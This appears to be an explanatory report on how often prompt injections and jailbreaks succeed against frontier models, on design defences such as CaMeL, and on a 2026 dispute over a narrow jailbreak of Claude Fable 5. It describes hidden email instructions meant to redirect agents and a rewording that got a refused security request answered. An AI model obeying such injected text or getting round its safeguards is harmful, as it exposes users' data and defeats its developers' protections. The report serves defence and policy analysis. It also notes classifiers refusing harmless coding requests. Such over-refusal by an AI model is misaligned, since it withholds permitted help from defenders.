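Developers have begun to publish how often injections succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and 100 attempts on a benchmark by Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reports figures for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI figures come from Cross and from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

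| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1; 10; 100 | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
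| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions | average over attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions | average over attacks | 2.87% |

Repeated tries help attackers less than they would if each try were independent. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try, so with independent tries they would succeed 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others, as with jailbreaks. Other models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did worse on the same benchmark, with attack success rates of up to 92%.

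The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that a model's robustness depends on where it is used. It resisted every attack in a coding environment but failed in most scenarios when it operated a screen. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model use a browser. The effect of the safeguards is less certain. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and if the test was that small, the difference could be due to chance.

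The rows of the table are not comparable, partly because a rate can count attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that worked on Fable 5, at least one of 200 independent attempts at a scenario would succeed about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios that failed at least once, the model is far safer. The same card gives 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8, about five times the rate for Fable 5 on either measure. The Fable 5 figure also covers Mythos 5, because the two are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic keeps this arrangement for the newest versions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

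The attackers also differ. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find injections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust. A model trained against GPT-Red may resist its attacks better than those of an unfamiliar attacker. TechRepublic adds that the percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

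OpenAI's figures show that hidden instructions succeeded far more often than direct attempts by a user to override higher-priority instructions. Direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% against GPT-6 Sol, while hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% and 2.87% of the time. If OpenAI's tests stayed the same, the success rate of direct attacks fell by about four-fifths from one model to the next, but that of hidden instructions fell by only about a quarter. A model's score against direct attacks is therefore a poor guide to how safely an agent can read a stranger's email.

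The strongest models have made the usual tests less informative. OpenAI says its latest models score too well on common robustness tests for the results to distinguish between them. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result of any model so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. The security company PromptArmor says its test of long office tasks, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Yet Kurakin and colleagues' AI agents successfully attacked a sister model, Gemini 4 Argon, in about a third of scenarios.

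### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

All these figures measure how often an injection fools the model. The risk to the user also depends on what happens next:

chance of harm = chance that the model is fooled × chance that a fooled model can do harm.

Training addresses the first factor, and the design of the system around the model can reduce the second. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing systems to do this because some attacks worked across so many models and scenarios that training each model better seems unlikely to be enough.

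The simplest defense is to remove one of the agent's tools. The programmer Simon Willison points out that an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send information out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the theft. An assistant that reads email but cannot send anything won't leak a password to an attacker, even if hidden instructions fool the model, but it also can't reply to email.

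*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that lets an agent keep more of its tools. CaMeL splits the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against security rules.

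Suppose a user asks CaMeL to find a plumber's invoice and enter the amount in a budget spreadsheet. The first model writes a program with three steps: find the email, extract the amount and write it in the spreadsheet. The second model then reads the email. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the instruction may mislead the second model, but that model cannot add a fourth step to the program. In other tasks, the address a message is sent to may come from an email. The rules can then block the message or require the user to confirm the address.

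With CaMeL, the difficulty of causing harm therefore no longer depends on the model's robustness. The models inside it are as easy to fool as before, but if the software and its rules contain no mistakes, an attacker can't trigger an action that the system rules out, however many times they try. The failed defences that relied on prompts, by contrast, left the same model to decide whether to obey a hidden instruction.

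Agents protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% without a defence. They also used roughly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. Two of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested had a much larger effect, roughly halving the number of completed tasks. The tests used different models, so the comparison is only approximate.

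CaMeL's guarantee covers actions, and an attacker may not need to change any. Ana's cheese poem would get through, because the user asked for text from the second model and the hidden line only changes what that text contains. The plumber's email could make the second model report the wrong amount. In the contract deadline example, CaMeL would stop the agent from marking the message as read, since the user had only asked about urgent emails. But if the second model reads all the emails together, the fake marketing email might still make it leave the deadline out of the summary.

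Design helps least when the agent's job includes the action an attacker wants. In one kind of scenario in the 2026 contest, an agent reviewed proposed changes to a program. To approve good changes, the agent needs the power to approve, and its decision has to depend on text that a stranger wrote. A rule could require the user to confirm every approval, but the user would then have to do part of the review, and people who see many such requests tend to accept them without reading. Dziemian and colleagues note that the full record of an agent's actions is usually too long and complicated for users to check.

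The loss of usefulness is probably also greater for open-ended work than it is on AgentDojo. Most of that benchmark's tasks are short office jobs that a model can plan completely in advance. An agent fixing a bug often has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next, and the message may contain an attacker's text. If the system lets the message change the plan, a hidden instruction can change it too, but if the plan is fixed, the agent may be unable to finish the repair.

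## The 2026 dispute over a bypass of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious and had no agreed way to measure its seriousness.

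### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Only a small group of security organisations could use Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to stop the public from using these abilities. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. At launch, Anthropic said it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and costly to find.

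Researchers soon reported successful attacks on Fable 5. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes tests by 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models. On the first day, 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The shutdown cut the tests short, so 11 is a minimum. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) used automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The strongest kind succeeded on 6.1% of harmful requests to Fable 5 and 11.5% of those to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore looks about eight times as robust as Opus 4.8 against known jailbreaks but only about twice as robust against adaptive attacks.

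The report that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called government officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

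The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

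### The government's reasons

The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The next day, the White House adviser David Sacks said on X that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said the government had then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks also said that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon, and could hardly claim that a jailbreak that let people use it was not serious (New Kerala, 2026).

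A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group. Nolan writes that they suspected the group of using the jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware writes that they suspected it of gaining access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

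In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said CAISI is the part of the department responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts considered the original safeguards strong, though they may have reached that view only after the order.

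The government's legal authority was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreign user's questions counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives its parameters.

One can still defend a temporary withdrawal. Officials had little time to judge a new model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and if one team had found a narrow jailbreak, another might soon find a broader one. TheZvi concludes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak, but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked.

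### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic gave the researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. According to Moussouris in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers tested the model on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one wording of a code-security request and complied with another. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing repairs to the code.

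A model must find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same answers to find a program's weaknesses. But Moussouris argues that defenders need this kind of help, and that making the model refuse it would mainly harm them. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the export controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than Moussouris's account, because the signatories she knew had not read the researchers' report.

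Anthropic made a similar argument on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the demonstration the company reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but it still described everything the technique got the model to do as routine defensive work. Yet when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic listed exploit development among the things its classifiers should block. The safeguards therefore seem to have missed something they were meant to stop, even if this exploit was easy to write.

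### What the existence of a bypass proves

The Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak by the usual definition, but that alone was weak evidence of danger. Anthropic had given the classifiers a wide safety margin, so they refused many requests that were probably harmless, and a tester who bypasses even an unnecessary refusal can report a jailbreak. A cautious model could therefore have more reported jailbreaks than a permissive one without giving attackers more help. Anthropic argued that developers could hardly release new models if any narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing one.

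The jailbreak seems to have taken little effort to find. If the researchers began when Fable 5 came out, they needed less than three days, including the manual work they did after the model answered. This is consistent with testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing before the release, because the researchers' jailbreak was narrow.

The technique worked on several flaws but, according to the published accounts, on only one kind of task. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic reports that it got the model to help with other tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a network. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

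It is less clear whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The specific answers in the Amazon report were therefore of little use to an attacker who could use one of those models instead.

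But these tests do not show whether the jailbreak would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only Mythos can find, because weaker models can also find the flaws used in the tests. Testers would have to use the jailbreak on code with much harder flaws, and Anthropic's account mentions no such test. Sacks's claim that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities also needs evidence from such a test.

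### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its criteria resemble those of the Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating and include how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. The scores on these criteria add up to a grade from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

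If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the Amazon report, that jailbreak would probably get a grade of CJS-0 however easy it was to find. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that gives this result. Reviewers can raise the calculated grade, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix, but they can't lower it, which limits how far a developer could play down a finding.

A jailbreak's grade also depends on what attackers can already do, so the scale does not measure how hard a model is to attack. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could yet find Log4Shell, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would be severe. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A jailbreak can become less severe as other tools improve, even if the model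 is just as easy to attack.

### How access returned

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

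By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the particular technique, but the 99% figure does not measure how well the classifier would stop a different wording. She was right about the effect on defenders, since Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

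### Why the July test found no universal jailbreak

Four weeks after Fable 5 returned, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak for the model. This is compatible with the Amazon report, because FAR.AI counted an attack as universal only if it worked on most of the requests in a domain, and the Amazon technique worked on one kind of task. The Amazon researchers' second wording probably worked because, unlike FAR.AI's requests, it looked like ordinary defensive work. The Amazon technique would therefore probably not have counted as universal even before Anthropic added the new classifier.

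FAR.AI almost certainly tested Fable 5 with the new classifier, since the public had been able to use the original version for only three days. FAR.AI's results cannot show exactly how robust the model was in June. But the new classifier probably does not explain most of the result, because it targeted one kind of hacking request and Fable 5 also resisted every attack in the four domains unrelated to hacking. Anthropic has since changed the safeguards again, loosening those for biology in August.

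### Where to report a jailbreak

Researchers often have no good way to tell a developer about a jailbreak. In the AI Frontiers article, Rich Barton-Cooper, a manager at the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting one. For jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids researchers to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them.

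Other developers offer less. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step instructions for making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore such reports because a record of a known danger could later help someone sue them.

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of that model that help with hacking. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and jailbreaks that help with weapons remain under stricter rules.

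Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearing house, modelled on a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company and keep the details secret for a limited time. It would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long the developer takes to fix them. These figures would be better evidence of how hard models are to attack than the successes that researchers and companies choose to announce.

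A clearing house could also have independently assessed the Amazon report. In June, the public had to rely on Anthropic, on an expert it had consulted, and on officials who wanted the model withdrawn.
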